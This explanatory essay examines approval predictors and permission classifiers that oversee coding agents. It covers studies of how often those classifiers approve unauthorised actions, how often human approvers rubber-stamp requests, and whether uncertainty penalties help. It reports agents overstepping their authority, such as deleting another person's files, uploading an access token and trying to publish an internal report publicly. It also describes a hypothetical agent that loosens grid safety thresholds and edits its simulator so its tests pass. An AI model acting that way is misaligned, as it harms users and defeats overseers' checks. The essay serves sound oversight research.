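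In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues gave the same 128 tasks to a newer version of Claude Code and to two similar products, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). Claude Code's classifier approved 54% of its agent's unauthorised actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. None of the three was significantly more likely to block an unauthorised action than an authorised one. The figure for Claude Code is rough, because its agent proposed only 24 unauthorised actions. The classifier approved 13 of them the first time, then 10 and 16 when the researchers submitted the same actions twice more.

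In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The user would only have accepted the deletion of their own files but did not say so. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the classifier approved. Of the 143 unauthorised actions in the study, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in the results of earlier commands.

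The researchers then added a sentence to each request that stated the limits, and had the classifiers judge the same actions again.

| Classifier | Unauthorised actions approved, original request | With limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

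Most of the original errors therefore came from missing information about what the user wanted. Even an excellent predictor has to guess without it. Of the actions they first reviewed, Codex's classifier approved 91% and Qwen Code's approved 74%, both too many, since the correct share was 58% in each case. Claude Code's approved slightly too few, 61% instead of 68%. All three nevertheless approved most of the unauthorised actions.

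Using a stronger model did not solve the problem. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer whenever the second stage consulted it, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false refusals rose from 23 to 134. Jing and colleagues met a similar problem with a small model that often gave answers their software couldn't read. Each unreadable answer blocked the operation, so the model seemed to stop forbidden operations that it had never judged.

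Some errors remained after the researchers told the classifiers the limits. If a command identifies a job only by number, a classifier can't tell whose job it is without reading earlier results. In tests with a common checking procedure, classifiers that had been told the limits approved 60% of unauthorised job cancellations when they couldn't read those results, and 4% when they could. Anthropic had left such results out partly because including them, along with the agent's messages, made its classifier worse at catching overeager actions.

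Codex's classifier also approved some actions it had rated as poorly authorised. In one run, it gave 76 of the 84 unauthorised actions a low rating for authorisation. It blocked all 46 of those it rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, nearly always describing the effects as small or reversible. These are still false approvals, though a user might forgive some of them.

The agents had also been guessing at the limits. When the three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an unauthorised action. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with no permission check, in which removing the statement of what the user had consented to raised Claude Code's rate of overeager behaviour from 0.0% to 17.1%. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports that several agents crossed at least one boundary in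 55.8% to 67.8% of runs on vaguely worded tasks, and that hints about how much damage an action could do barely reduced their willingness to act.

An approval classifier reviews only the actions its agent has decided to take. If the request leaves something out and both models make the same wrong assumption about it, the classifier will approve the agent's mistake. This seems especially likely in Qwen Code, where the same model served as both agent and classifier in the study by Yang and colleagues.

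### Why the developers' figures are lower

OpenAI's own tests of Auto-review, Codex's classifier, also produced much lower error rates than the ambiguous tasks did. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) reported in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the classifier approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside the agent's sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where the agent can work freely. It denied 90.3% of artificial overeager actions, so it missed about 10%, compared with 93% in the later study.

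The gap probably comes mainly from the choice of test cases, though the versions tested also differed. The 128 ambiguous tasks left out information that the classifier needed, while OpenAI's artificial cases covered actions such as weakening security settings, which are easier to recognise as dangerous. Neither result estimates how often the classifier fails in ordinary use. OpenAI warns in its documentation that mistakes can happen "especially in adversarial or unusual contexts", but gives no separate error rate for unusual contexts.

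Anthropic has also improved its classifier through outside testing. It hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that these attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in normal use.

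### How people compare

A classifier that misses 17% of overeager actions may still be safer than the person it replaces. In August, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That doesn't prove users are careless, since most requests are probably harmless. But users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely than individual commands.

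Anthropic tested whether people block dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

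The classifier missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Having a typical tester check every command the classifier approved would therefore have prevented about 5% of its misses.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose files were at risk. The commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous, while a real overeager action can look like a sensible next step. The experiment is good evidence that people approve requests without checking them carefully, but the gap between people and the classifier might be smaller in ordinary work.

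Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of those with manual approval.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. People chose which mode to use, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also depend on which incidents the safety systems flagged. Flagging more trivial incidents in auto mode, for example, would lower the share of serious ones even if auto mode were no safer. All these figures come from the company that sells the product, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

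Independent surveys support the finding that people approve out of habit. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices did this more often than those who didn't. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Most of the actions that overstepped the agent's authority went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them.

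### What a predictor would learn from clicks

Permission requests are an attractive source of training data for approval predictors because they produce a huge number of labelled examples. However, the labels are clicks made in a second or two, and they don't always match the overseer's considered judgement, which is what the predictor is meant to predict. Better training brings the predictions closer to the clicks, but it doesn't make the clicks a more accurate record of that judgement.

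Suppose a developer trained a predictor on the testers' clicks. The testers approved 86.4% of the clearly dangerous commands, so a predictor that had learned their behaviour perfectly would give such a command an 86% chance of approval. Under the payoffs used earlier, an agent acts when this probability exceeds 80%, so it would run the command. If the predictor also accounted for the user having already answered 50 requests, the probability would rise to about 95%. None of this error comes from novelty, and collecting more clicks would only make the predictor more certain.

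The predictor wouldn't learn much about danger from the rejections either. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous and users reject 30 of the 1,000, in line with the 97% approval rate. If users catch dangerous requests as rarely as the testers did, only one or two of those 30 rejections would involve danger. Users presumably reject the others for ordinary reasons, such as preferring a different approach, so the predictor would mostly learn to predict that kind of rejection.

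Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because users may approve out of fatigue. Auto mode uses written rules instead of learning directly from users' clicks. But clicks can still distort how developers measure a classifier. OpenAI calculated Auto-review's 99.1% approval rate on requests that users had already approved. If users carelessly approved some requests they should have denied, Auto-review's approvals of those requests were counted as successes when they should have been counted as false approvals.

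*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) tested a predictor that learned from people's permission decisions. Participants decided whether an AI assistant could share particular pieces of their data to complete a task. The predictor combined a language model, which read some of a user's past decisions, with a method that finds users who make similar choices. It was right 85.1% of the time, but it granted 15.2% of the permissions that users had refused.

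Some of the decisions the predictor learned from were probably mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that the assistant needed a piece of data, they shared it 78.2% of the time. The researchers trained and tested the predictor only on "always share" and "never share" answers, which are likely the clearer cases.

One user was generally willing to share data about travel, health and the smart home, but tended to refuse for finance, shopping and social life. The predictor was right about this user only 49.0% of the time. The researchers suspect that it generalized the user's willingness to share from the first three areas to the last three, and the user's reluctance from the last three to the first three.

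When the study's predictor had no record of a user's past decisions, it wrongly granted 30.6% of the permissions that users had refused, twice as many as with a full history. It also wrongly refused about 34% of the permissions they had granted, up from 14.8%. Lack of history therefore led to more false approvals even though the predictor approved fewer requests overall than the users did (roughly 55% versus 69%).

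## Are the mistakes harmless or harmful?

When an approval predictor misjudges a novel action, the agent may waste a minute or delete a database. Christiano expected approval-directed agents to fail mildly, but his main example was a careless overseer. Only part of his argument applies to a faulty predictor.

### A careless overseer and a faulty predictor

In his essay on Arbital, Christiano imagines an overseer, Hugh, who is so apathetic that he evaluates proposed actions only superficially. An agent with a badly specified goal would work against its users and have a reason to hide the problem. An agent that followed Hugh's ratings would "just behave lackadaisically", and people would soon notice, unless Hugh had deliberately approved of actions that concealed the mistake. Christiano adds that the same principle "sometimes applies" when the overseer is sound but the agent reasons incorrectly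 about him, as an agent with a faulty predictor does.

Part of the argument still holds. An approval-directed agent chooses each action for its predicted rating, so it gains nothing by hiding an earlier mistake. But it might hide one by accident, for example if the predictor treats deleting log files as ordinary cleanup.

But Christiano's example also relies on Hugh having looked at the action, however briefly. Even an apathetic owner would probably object if asked whether to cancel the home insurance, but a faulty predictor can approve the cancellation without anyone looking at it. One of Christiano's replies to his critics, as summarised in IssaRice's *Possibility of act-based agents*, is that obviously catastrophic actions will look bad to the overseer. That is true, but it doesn't help if the predictor is wrong about how they will look.

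The weakest part of the argument is the claim that mistakes will be corrected quickly. Someone has to see the results, and Hugh, the overseer, is away at the beach. The mistake also has to be one that people can recover from.

### Incompetence and misdirected competence

AI safety researchers call a failure benign when a system meets a situation it can't handle and performs badly. They call it malign when the system keeps acting competently but pursues something nobody intended. The terms describe how a failure comes about, not how much damage it does, so a coding agent that wipes a production database because it mistook the database for a test copy has failed benignly.

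Anthropic lists four reasons why a coding agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may exceed its authority while trying to help, misjudge how much an action will affect, follow instructions planted by an attacker, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic says it doesn't currently see agents pursuing their own goals. Yet its internal incident log includes cases where agents deleted remote branches of code after misinterpreting an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and tried to change a production database.

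Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistently language models fail. They asked a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into bias, which stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, which doesn't. On science questions and programming tasks, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The researchers conclude that future AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

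The models in those tests date from 2025. An industrial accident can also do as much damage as sabotage, and a model can be consistently wrong without having a goal, as when it gives the same wrong answer to a quiz question every time. The distinction between consistent and inconsistent errors still matters for approval predictors. A network that outputs a single score normally gives the same input the same score every time, so its errors are mostly consistent, and consistent errors can combine.

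*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes how this might happen with a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its designers reward it for reducing outages and passing periodic tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then modifies the simulator so its code still passes. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

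That agent maximises a reward for outcomes, but an approval predictor could lead to the same behaviour. Suppose the predictor had learned from routine maintenance that overseers approve of changes that reduce outages. It would then give high ratings to loosening one threshold after another. The predictor's own failure is benign, because it has only applied a rule to cases that the rule doesn't fit. The failure of the system as a whole is malign, because the agent competently works towards an end that nobody intended.

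### Why an error might come to nothing

Most possible actions achieve very little. Marklund and colleagues point out that an agent taking random actions on the grid's software would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because it takes significant skill just to write a change that the maintainers accept. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network would fall over and not get up. They also note that most published examples of reward hacking have been benign. If a predictor's errors led an agent to choose at random from everything it could do, nearly all the errors would be harmless.

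Harm also often takes several steps. An approval-directed agent looks for individual actions that score well, not sequences. According to IssaRice, Christiano thinks a harmful sequence goes ahead only if every action in it gets high approval. If a predictor wrongly approves 17% of harmful steps, and its errors are independent, it approves every step of a plan with five harmful steps about once in 7,000 attempts. But if all five steps share the feature that the predictor misjudges, as the threshold changes do, it could approve the whole plan 17% of the time.

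IssaRice adds that this argument seems to depend on what counts as a single action. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks in which Claude Code's auto mode let a destructive command through. In one, the user asked the agent to deploy a project with a particular tool, which also replaced some of the project's source code with a comment. In the other, a command for updating a database also deleted three of its tables. Both times the agent ran exactly what the user had requested, and one approval covered everything the program did.

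A weak approval signal can also leave an agent inactive. This may have happened to the agent Heath trained with learned approval, which had no other source of skill. A coding agent, by contrast, can write and run commands before anyone attaches an approval predictor to it. If the predictor's scores were uninformative but usually above the threshold, the agent would do what it had already planned.

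### Why an error might do damage

A competent agent discards most useless actions before the predictor sees a proposal. Anthropic describes three proposals from its own staff's sessions that auto mode blocked, and any of them could have done serious damage if the classifier had approved it. One agent tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of programs on a computing cluster) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs on hundreds of GPUs. Another needed read-only access to billing records and chose a role with full administrative control. A third failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public website.

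Marklund and colleagues make a more general argument that competence is the source of the danger. An agent that knows nothing about its surroundings or its designer's preferences is useless but fairly safe. A highly capable agent that maximises a reward unrelated to those preferences does much worse, because it can rearrange the world to suit that reward. The researchers prove a lower bound on how much a designer must specify to prevent this. Let $V^\dagger$ be the lowest acceptable performance, $\epsilon$ roughly the performance that results from maximising an unrelated reward, and $p$ the best chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. When $\epsilon$ is very small, a safe reward has to contain at least about

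$$\frac{V^\dagger}{p}\,\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

bits of information about the designer's preferences. If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, and $\epsilon$ and $p$ are both one in a million, that comes to about 10 million bits. A yes-or-no rating supplies at most one bit.

The bound applies to rewards that depend only on outcomes, which the researchers contrast with objectives that evaluate actions directly, as approval does. But this difference is small if a single action can be an entire plan and the overseer rates plans mainly by their results. The bound also assumes that the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of others, or helps only for those in the same group. That is too pessimistic for a predictor built on a language model, which has learned a lot about human preferences before being trained on any ratings.

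Actions with large effects are probably also rare among the rated examples. A developer may approve hundreds of small edits for every change to a production database, and may never review a cluster-wide deletion. If so, the predictor has the least evidence about the actions where a mistake would do the most harm.

Some harm is also permanent. In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), Christiano defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. He assumes the agent has no time to consult anyone while acting. He would therefore measure a learning method's probability of a catastrophe separately from how well the agent does if none occurs.

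*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models the expected harm from an agent's decision as a product,

$$\text{expected harm} = P(\text{harmful action}) \times \text{severity} \times \text{blast radius},$$

where the blast radius is how widely people feel the harm. One of its results is that neither reviewing actions nor being able to undo them can substitute for prevention when the harm is irreversible. Christiano's expectation that people will notice mistakes quickly offers little comfort in such cases.

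Developers can also misjudge which actions are reversible. Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside a project without a check, partly because version control allows the user to review those edits later. In Ji and colleagues' simulated tasks, some of these files were the live records of jobs and stored data. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored data, it edited the record directly. These edits made up 49 of the 78 unauthorised actions that auto mode allowed in the clean-up tasks.

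### Counting errors and adding up their cost

Consider 10,000 proposed actions, 50 of them harmful, and a classifier with the error rates that Anthropic first reported for auto mode. It misses 17% of the harmful actions and blocks 0.4% of the harmless ones, so it makes

$$9{,}950 \times 0.004 \approx 40 \text{ false refusals} \quad\text{and}\quad 50 \times 0.17 = 8.5 \text{ false approvals}.$$

By count, 82% of the errors are harmless. But Anthropic says that a false refusal leads to only one retry. If one harmful action is as bad as 100 retries, the false approvals are equivalent to 850 retries and the false refusals to 40. False approvals then account for more than 95% of the loss.

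The share of harmful proposals makes a large difference:

| Harmful proposals in 10,000 | False refusals | False approvals | Cost of false approvals, in retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.17 | 17 |
| 10 | 40 | 1.7 | 170 |
| 50 | 40 | 8.5 | 850 |
| 230 | 39 | 39 | 3,910 |
| 1,000 | 36 | 170 | 17,000 |

If $m$ is the miss rate, $f$ the false-refusal rate and $c$ the cost of a harmful action in retries, false approvals cause most of the loss once the share of harmful proposals exceeds

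$$\frac{f}{f + cm}.$$

With the figures above, this happens when between two and three in 10,000 proposals are harmful. False approvals become the more common error only when about 230 in 10,000 are harmful. If 50 in 10,000 are harmful, harm makes up most of the loss once a harmful action is as bad as about five retries.

The actual share depends heavily on what users ask for. Yang and colleagues found that when a request named its target directly, Claude Code and Codex never proposed an unauthorised action, and Qwen Code proposed one for 3% of requests. When the request gave only a range of ticket numbers and left out the word "my", Claude Code and Qwen Code each proposed one for 31% of requests, and Codex for 75%.

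On ambiguous tasks, false approvals can outnumber false refusals. Ji and colleagues counted 115 false approvals and 22 false refusals among 253 actions. In Yang and colleagues' study, Codex's classifier made 78 false approvals and 12 false refusals, although Claude Code's made 13 false approvals and 19 false refusals. Every unauthorised action counts equally in these figures, though some would have done little damage.

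An average can also hide most of the risk. Suppose that 99 in 100 false approvals each do as much harm as 10 retries, and the other one does as much as 100,000. The 8.5 false approvals in the example would then do as much harm as about 8,600 retries on average. But 92% of batches of 10,000 actions would contain no severe mistake, and in those batches the developer would see harm equal to only about 85 retries.

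In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) leave safety out of each agent's overall score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could otherwise get a good average. They report safety separately, as one minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. But they give a minor violation a severity of 0.25 and a major one a severity of 1, so a deleted production database would count only four times as much as a minor violation. A scale for comparing how much harm errors do would need a far wider range.

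### What the bridge example adds

An agent can take the cost of a mistake into account only if the ratings reflect it. In Christiano's bridge example, with a 1% chance of collapse, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 if Hugh's ratings only mark the best action, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives 1 to a safe crossing and −1,000 to a collapse, crossing has an expected rating of

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-1{,}000) = -9.01.$$

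Arthur then stops, provided that stopping has a rating of about 0.

The rating scale determines how far Arthur must underestimate the risk of collapse before it crosses a dangerous bridge. When ratings only mark the best action, Arthur crosses any bridge that it thinks is less than 50% likely to collapse, so it would accept a 1% risk even if it estimated that risk accurately. On the wider scale, it crosses only when it puts the risk below about 0.1%, so it would have to underestimate a 1% risk tenfold before crossing.

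This suggests a better argument for harmless errors than the story of the apathetic overseer. Suppose that ratings measure how good or bad an action is, and that the predictor approves anything above a threshold $t$. A false approval then means that $\hat r > t > r^*$, and so

$$t - r^* \;<\; \hat r - r^* .$$

If a predictor scores how good an action is, any action it wrongly approves can fall short of acceptable by no more than the predictor's error, so small errors can do only a little harm and a disaster requires a very large one. A predictor trained on yes-or-no answers has no such protection, because an error of a couple of percentage points could be enough for it to approve either ordering the wrong lunch or erasing a disk.

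But ratings with a wide range are harder to learn from. If Hugh rates crossings by how they turn out, and each has a 1% risk of collapse, there is a 37% chance that 100 rated crossings include no collapse. The average rating would then be 1, the same as for perfectly safe bridges. A single collapse would lower it to −9.01. What the predictor learns about risky bridges would therefore depend largely on whether its training data happened to include a collapse.

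Christiano also recommends that Hugh give risky behaviour a bad rating even if it turns out well. If Hugh rated all 100 of those crossings at about −9, each one would teach the predictor about the danger. For this to work, Hugh has to know how risky each crossing looked to Arthur, which is one reason Christiano wants overseers to understand what an agent is thinking and why.

### Is the predictor less confident when more is at stake?

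A developer can send borderline cases to a person, so false approvals with scores near the threshold are relatively easy to prevent. Confident false approvals are more dangerous. A predictor may be confident about a novel action because it defaults to the 97% approval rate in its training set, or because the action shares some feature with approved ones. Neither reason is related to how much damage the action could do.

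General-purpose language models can often recognise a dangerous action, but evidence is mixed on whether this makes them suitably careful. Codex's classifier was stricter with unauthorised actions that it rated high-risk. Ji and colleagues compared Claude Code's behaviour in low-impact settings, such as a queue for development jobs, with its behaviour in high-impact settings, such as the equivalent production queue.

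| | Low-impact setting | High-impact setting |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions blocked | 12% | 25% |
| Authorised actions blocked | 9% | 35% |

Auto mode blocked more actions, both authorised and unauthorised, when the stakes were higher. In the high-impact setting, it blocked a larger share of the authorised actions than of the unauthorised ones. It apparently responded to danger without getting better at telling what the user wanted. The counts are small and include file edits that the classifier never saw, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

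The number of things an action might affect made no clear difference to the miss rate. Auto mode missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it described a broad group, but part of this gap came from differences in the mix of tasks. For job cancellations alone, the miss rate was 57% when the request gave one ticket number, 46% when it gave a range, and 58% when it gave a range without saying whose jobs to cancel.

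A classifier also can't respond to damage that its input doesn't show. The deployment tool that overwrote source code was a compiled program, so nothing in the command to run it indicated that it would do this. An overseer who saw the resulting changes would have objected immediately.

There is some evidence that auto mode's advantage over human approval extends to the worst cases. In the flagged sessions that Anthropic graded, it held at every severity level tested, on a scale from 0 (such as overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (such as leaking a company's entire source code). But the comparison is with people who approve almost everything, so it doesn't show that the classifier's remaining mistakes are mild.

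### When each side is right

Christiano's optimism is most plausible for an agent that learns its skills from the approval signal, because a bad signal leaves such an agent unable to do much. It is also plausible for a competent agent if each action is small and reversible and the predictor's errors have no common cause. A household assistant that only books restaurants and adjusts the heating comes close to meeting these conditions. The worst action its predictor wrongly approves might spoil an evening or raise a bill, and the owner would soon find out.

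If the owner also gives the assistant access to insurance policies and bank accounts, a single wrong approval can do lasting damage, even if the assistant has no hostile goal or long plan. A malign failure also requires a misjudged feature that many different actions share and an agent that keeps selecting actions with that feature. Searching widely for high-scoring actions makes such a failure more likely, because the search tends to select whatever the predictor overrates.

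A coding agent can face both situations within an hour. Reverting a bad edit to a saved file might take as much work as two retries, while restoring a production database might take as much work as 10,000, if anyone can restore it at all. With 50 harmful proposals in 10,000 and the error rates above, repairing the damage from false approvals would take the equivalent of 17 retries in the first case and 85,000 in the second, compared with the 40 lost to false refusals.

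## Can the predictor be made cautious about unfamiliar actions?

Pessimism means ranking actions by estimated approval minus a penalty for uncertainty. If $u(s,a)$ is an estimate of how far off the score is likely to be, the agent takes the action with the highest value of

$$\hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers can also leave the scores alone and limit how far the agent departs from ordinary behaviour. Either approach can stop an agent from chasing inflated scores, but both have trouble with harmful actions that look ordinary.

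### How a penalty changes the ranking

Suppose a familiar action scores 0.5, with a typical error of 0.2, and a novel action scores 1.5, with a typical error of 1.0. Without a penalty, the agent takes the novel action.

| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Familiar action | Novel action | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Novel |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Novel |
| 2 | 0.1 | −0.5 | Familiar |

The ranking flips at $\lambda = 1.25$. Smith and Winkler's correction also puts the familiar action ahead, but it requires knowing the average true rating and how much true ratings vary, while pessimism requires knowing only the size of the errors.

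If the novel action is actually worth 1.5 and the familiar one 0.5, the agent gets one point less because of the flip. With $\lambda = 2$, the novel action has to score above 2.1 to be chosen, which would happen only 27% of the time if the errors in its score are normally distributed.

The penalty usually has to be larger than the typical error, because an agent that compares many actions tends to pick one with an unusually large error. In the earlier example with 90 familiar and ten novel actions, all worth 0, the agent picked a novel action 97% of the time. A penalty with $\lambda = 2$ reduces this to about 17%, and $\lambda = 3$ to about 2%. But with 1,000 novel actions instead of ten, the agent picks a novel action more than 80% of the time even with $\lambda = 3$.

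Pessimism comes with a guarantee if no score is wrong by more than $\lambda u$. Let $k$ be the action with the highest penalised score and $j$ any other action. Then

$$r^*_k \;\ge\; \hat r_k - \lambda u_k \;\ge\; \hat r_j - \lambda u_j \;\ge\; r^*_j - 2\lambda u_j .$$

The agent therefore does nearly as well as it could with any low-uncertainty action, though it may miss an excellent high-uncertainty one. A gate that approves only actions whose penalised score exceeds the threshold would make no false approvals. Both results depend on $u$ being large whenever the error is large.

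The agent also needs a familiar option to fall back on. If predicted approval is equally uncertain for every available action, the penalty lowers all the scores equally and their ranking doesn't change. Doing nothing can serve as the fallback if the predictor can reliably estimate how the overseer would rate it.

### Disagreement among several models

The usual way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models from different random starting points and measure how much their scores differ. If five models rate an action 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 1.0 and 0.4, the average is 0.64 and the standard deviation is 0.34. A penalty with $\lambda = 1$ then lowers the score to 0.30.

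Training on comparisons complicates this, because one model could score every answer three points higher than another and still agree with it about which answers are better. The gap between their scores would then not indicate uncertainty about the ranking. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods, addresses this by adding a term to the training loss that keeps each model's scores centred on zero.

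Training several full reward models is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper substitutes. *RewardUQ* covers four:

- 20 small networks that all read the output of one language model
- eight sets of add-on weights for one language model
- one model run 20 times with random parts switched off
- a single linear layer, with a formula for uncertainty that depends on how well the training data cover an answer's features

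Of the four methods, the linear layer won most often, but the 20 small networks beat it on one of the three training datasets. The starting model mattered more than the method. The linear layer and the small networks both did much better on top of a model that developers had already tuned on about 26 million preference pairs.

*RewardUQ* counts a judgement as confident when the ranges around two answers' scores don't overlap, and its ranking penalises confident but wrong judgements. Larger models gained less on this measure than their accuracy would suggest, because they were more overconfident. The tests used a standard set of comparisons, so they don't show whether any of the methods would stop an agent from exploiting a reward model.

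### Predicted intervals

A reward model can also be trained to predict a range for each rating. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict several quantiles of the rating. The 90% quantile, for example, is the value that the rating should fall below 90% of the time. For this quantile, the training loss penalizes an underestimate nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size, so the loss is lowest when 90% of ratings fall below the prediction.

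The researchers then set the width of the intervals so that at least 90% of the ratings they had kept out of training fell inside. This step, called conformal calibration, guarantees that new ratings will fall inside at least 90% of the time on average if the new cases come from the same distribution.

That condition is a serious limitation for novel actions. Even when it holds, the intervals could miss every rating for a kind of action that makes up 5% of cases, as long as they covered 95% of the rest. Pan and colleagues also prove a stronger guarantee that applies to nearly every individual input, but it assumes that the predicted quantiles become accurate as the data grow, which is uncertain for actions unlike the training data.

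To test the intervals, the researchers used each method to pick the half of the test ratings it was most confident about, then measured the average error on that half.

| Ratings predicted | Random half | Half chosen by ensemble disagreement | Half chosen by interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.595 | 0.509 | 0.423 |
| Overall quality | 0.832 | 0.507 | 0.461 |
| Severity of harm | 0.206 | 0.167 | 0.016 |

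The intervals clearly helped show which predictions to trust. But the test ratings came from the same datasets as the training ratings, so this is evidence about fairly familiar answers.

Pan and colleagues also propose a way to use the intervals in reinforcement learning. Their formula shrinks an answer's lead over the group average by an uncertainty-dependent factor of the same form as Smith and Winkler's $\alpha$. In their example, a user asks for a brief tip. A rambling answer scores 20, a helpful one scores 8, and the group average is 9, so ordinary training would reinforce the rambling answer and discourage the helpful one. If the rambling answer has a wide interval, training with the formula would reinforce it much less. The helpful answer would still count as below average, because the rambling answer still raises the average. Pan and colleagues say their method reduces reward hacking,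 but they report only prediction accuracy on existing datasets.

### The caution experiment

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimated uncertainty with a single reward model and tested whether penalizing that uncertainty improved an agent's choices. They adapted a technique that encourages game-playing programs to explore, in which a network learns to predict some property of the situations a program has already seen. The network predicts badly in new situations, so the program earns a bonus wherever the prediction error is high. Yu and colleagues penalized high prediction error instead.

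Their network learned to predict the internal signals of a reward model as it processed ordinary answers to maths questions. This training required questions but no ratings. If $T$ is the reward model's actual signal for an answer and $P$ is the network's prediction, the penalised score is

$$\hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,\lVert P(s,a) - T(s,a)\rVert^2 .$$

A small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and the researchers compared choosing among them by the reward model's score, by the penalty alone, and by both together. The questions came from GSM8K (school maths problems), MATH-500 (harder maths problems) and BigBench-Hard (a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks). The researchers had trained the network only on answers to GSM8K questions. Since the questions had known answers, the researchers could check every choice.

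| Accuracy | Reward model only: peak | At N = 512 | Penalty only: peak | At N = 512 | Both: peak | At N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.3% | 80.3% | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 22.9% | 22.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

With the reward model alone, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew. Combining the penalty with the reward model's score prevented most of the fall on GSM8K but only about half of it on BigBench-Hard.

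On both of the harder sets, the penalty alone did better than the penalty combined with the reward model. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model's top-scoring answer out of 512 was right only a tenth as often as its top-scoring answer at the best smaller sample size. Its highest scores were therefore evidence that an answer was wrong, and adding them to the penalty cut accuracy from 22.1% to 11.0%. Subtracting an uncertainty penalty from a score makes sense only if higher scores tend to mean better answers.

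The reward model contributed little even on GSM8K. When the researchers varied the penalty's weight, accuracy at N = 512 rose from 71.2% with no penalty to 81.0% at the best weight they tried. It was still 79.8% when they ignored the reward model completely, so most of the benefit came from choosing typical answers.

Part of the improvement probably came from formatting. The instructions told the language model to put its final answer after four hash marks. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without the marks first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. A short, correct answer with the marks rose from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that on easier problems the penalty helps by filtering out badly formatted answers, many of which contain the right number. Filtering out answers without hash marks is useful in a maths test, but it is little evidence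 of whether the penalty would catch a dangerous command.

Two further tests show that how well the penalty works depends on how the developer measures novelty. When the network learned to predict the signals of a random network instead of those of the reward model, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. Larger networks that predicted the reward model's signals more accurately gave slightly worse results, because their predictions were also accurate for unusual answers. A developer could therefore weaken the penalty by making the network as accurate as possible.

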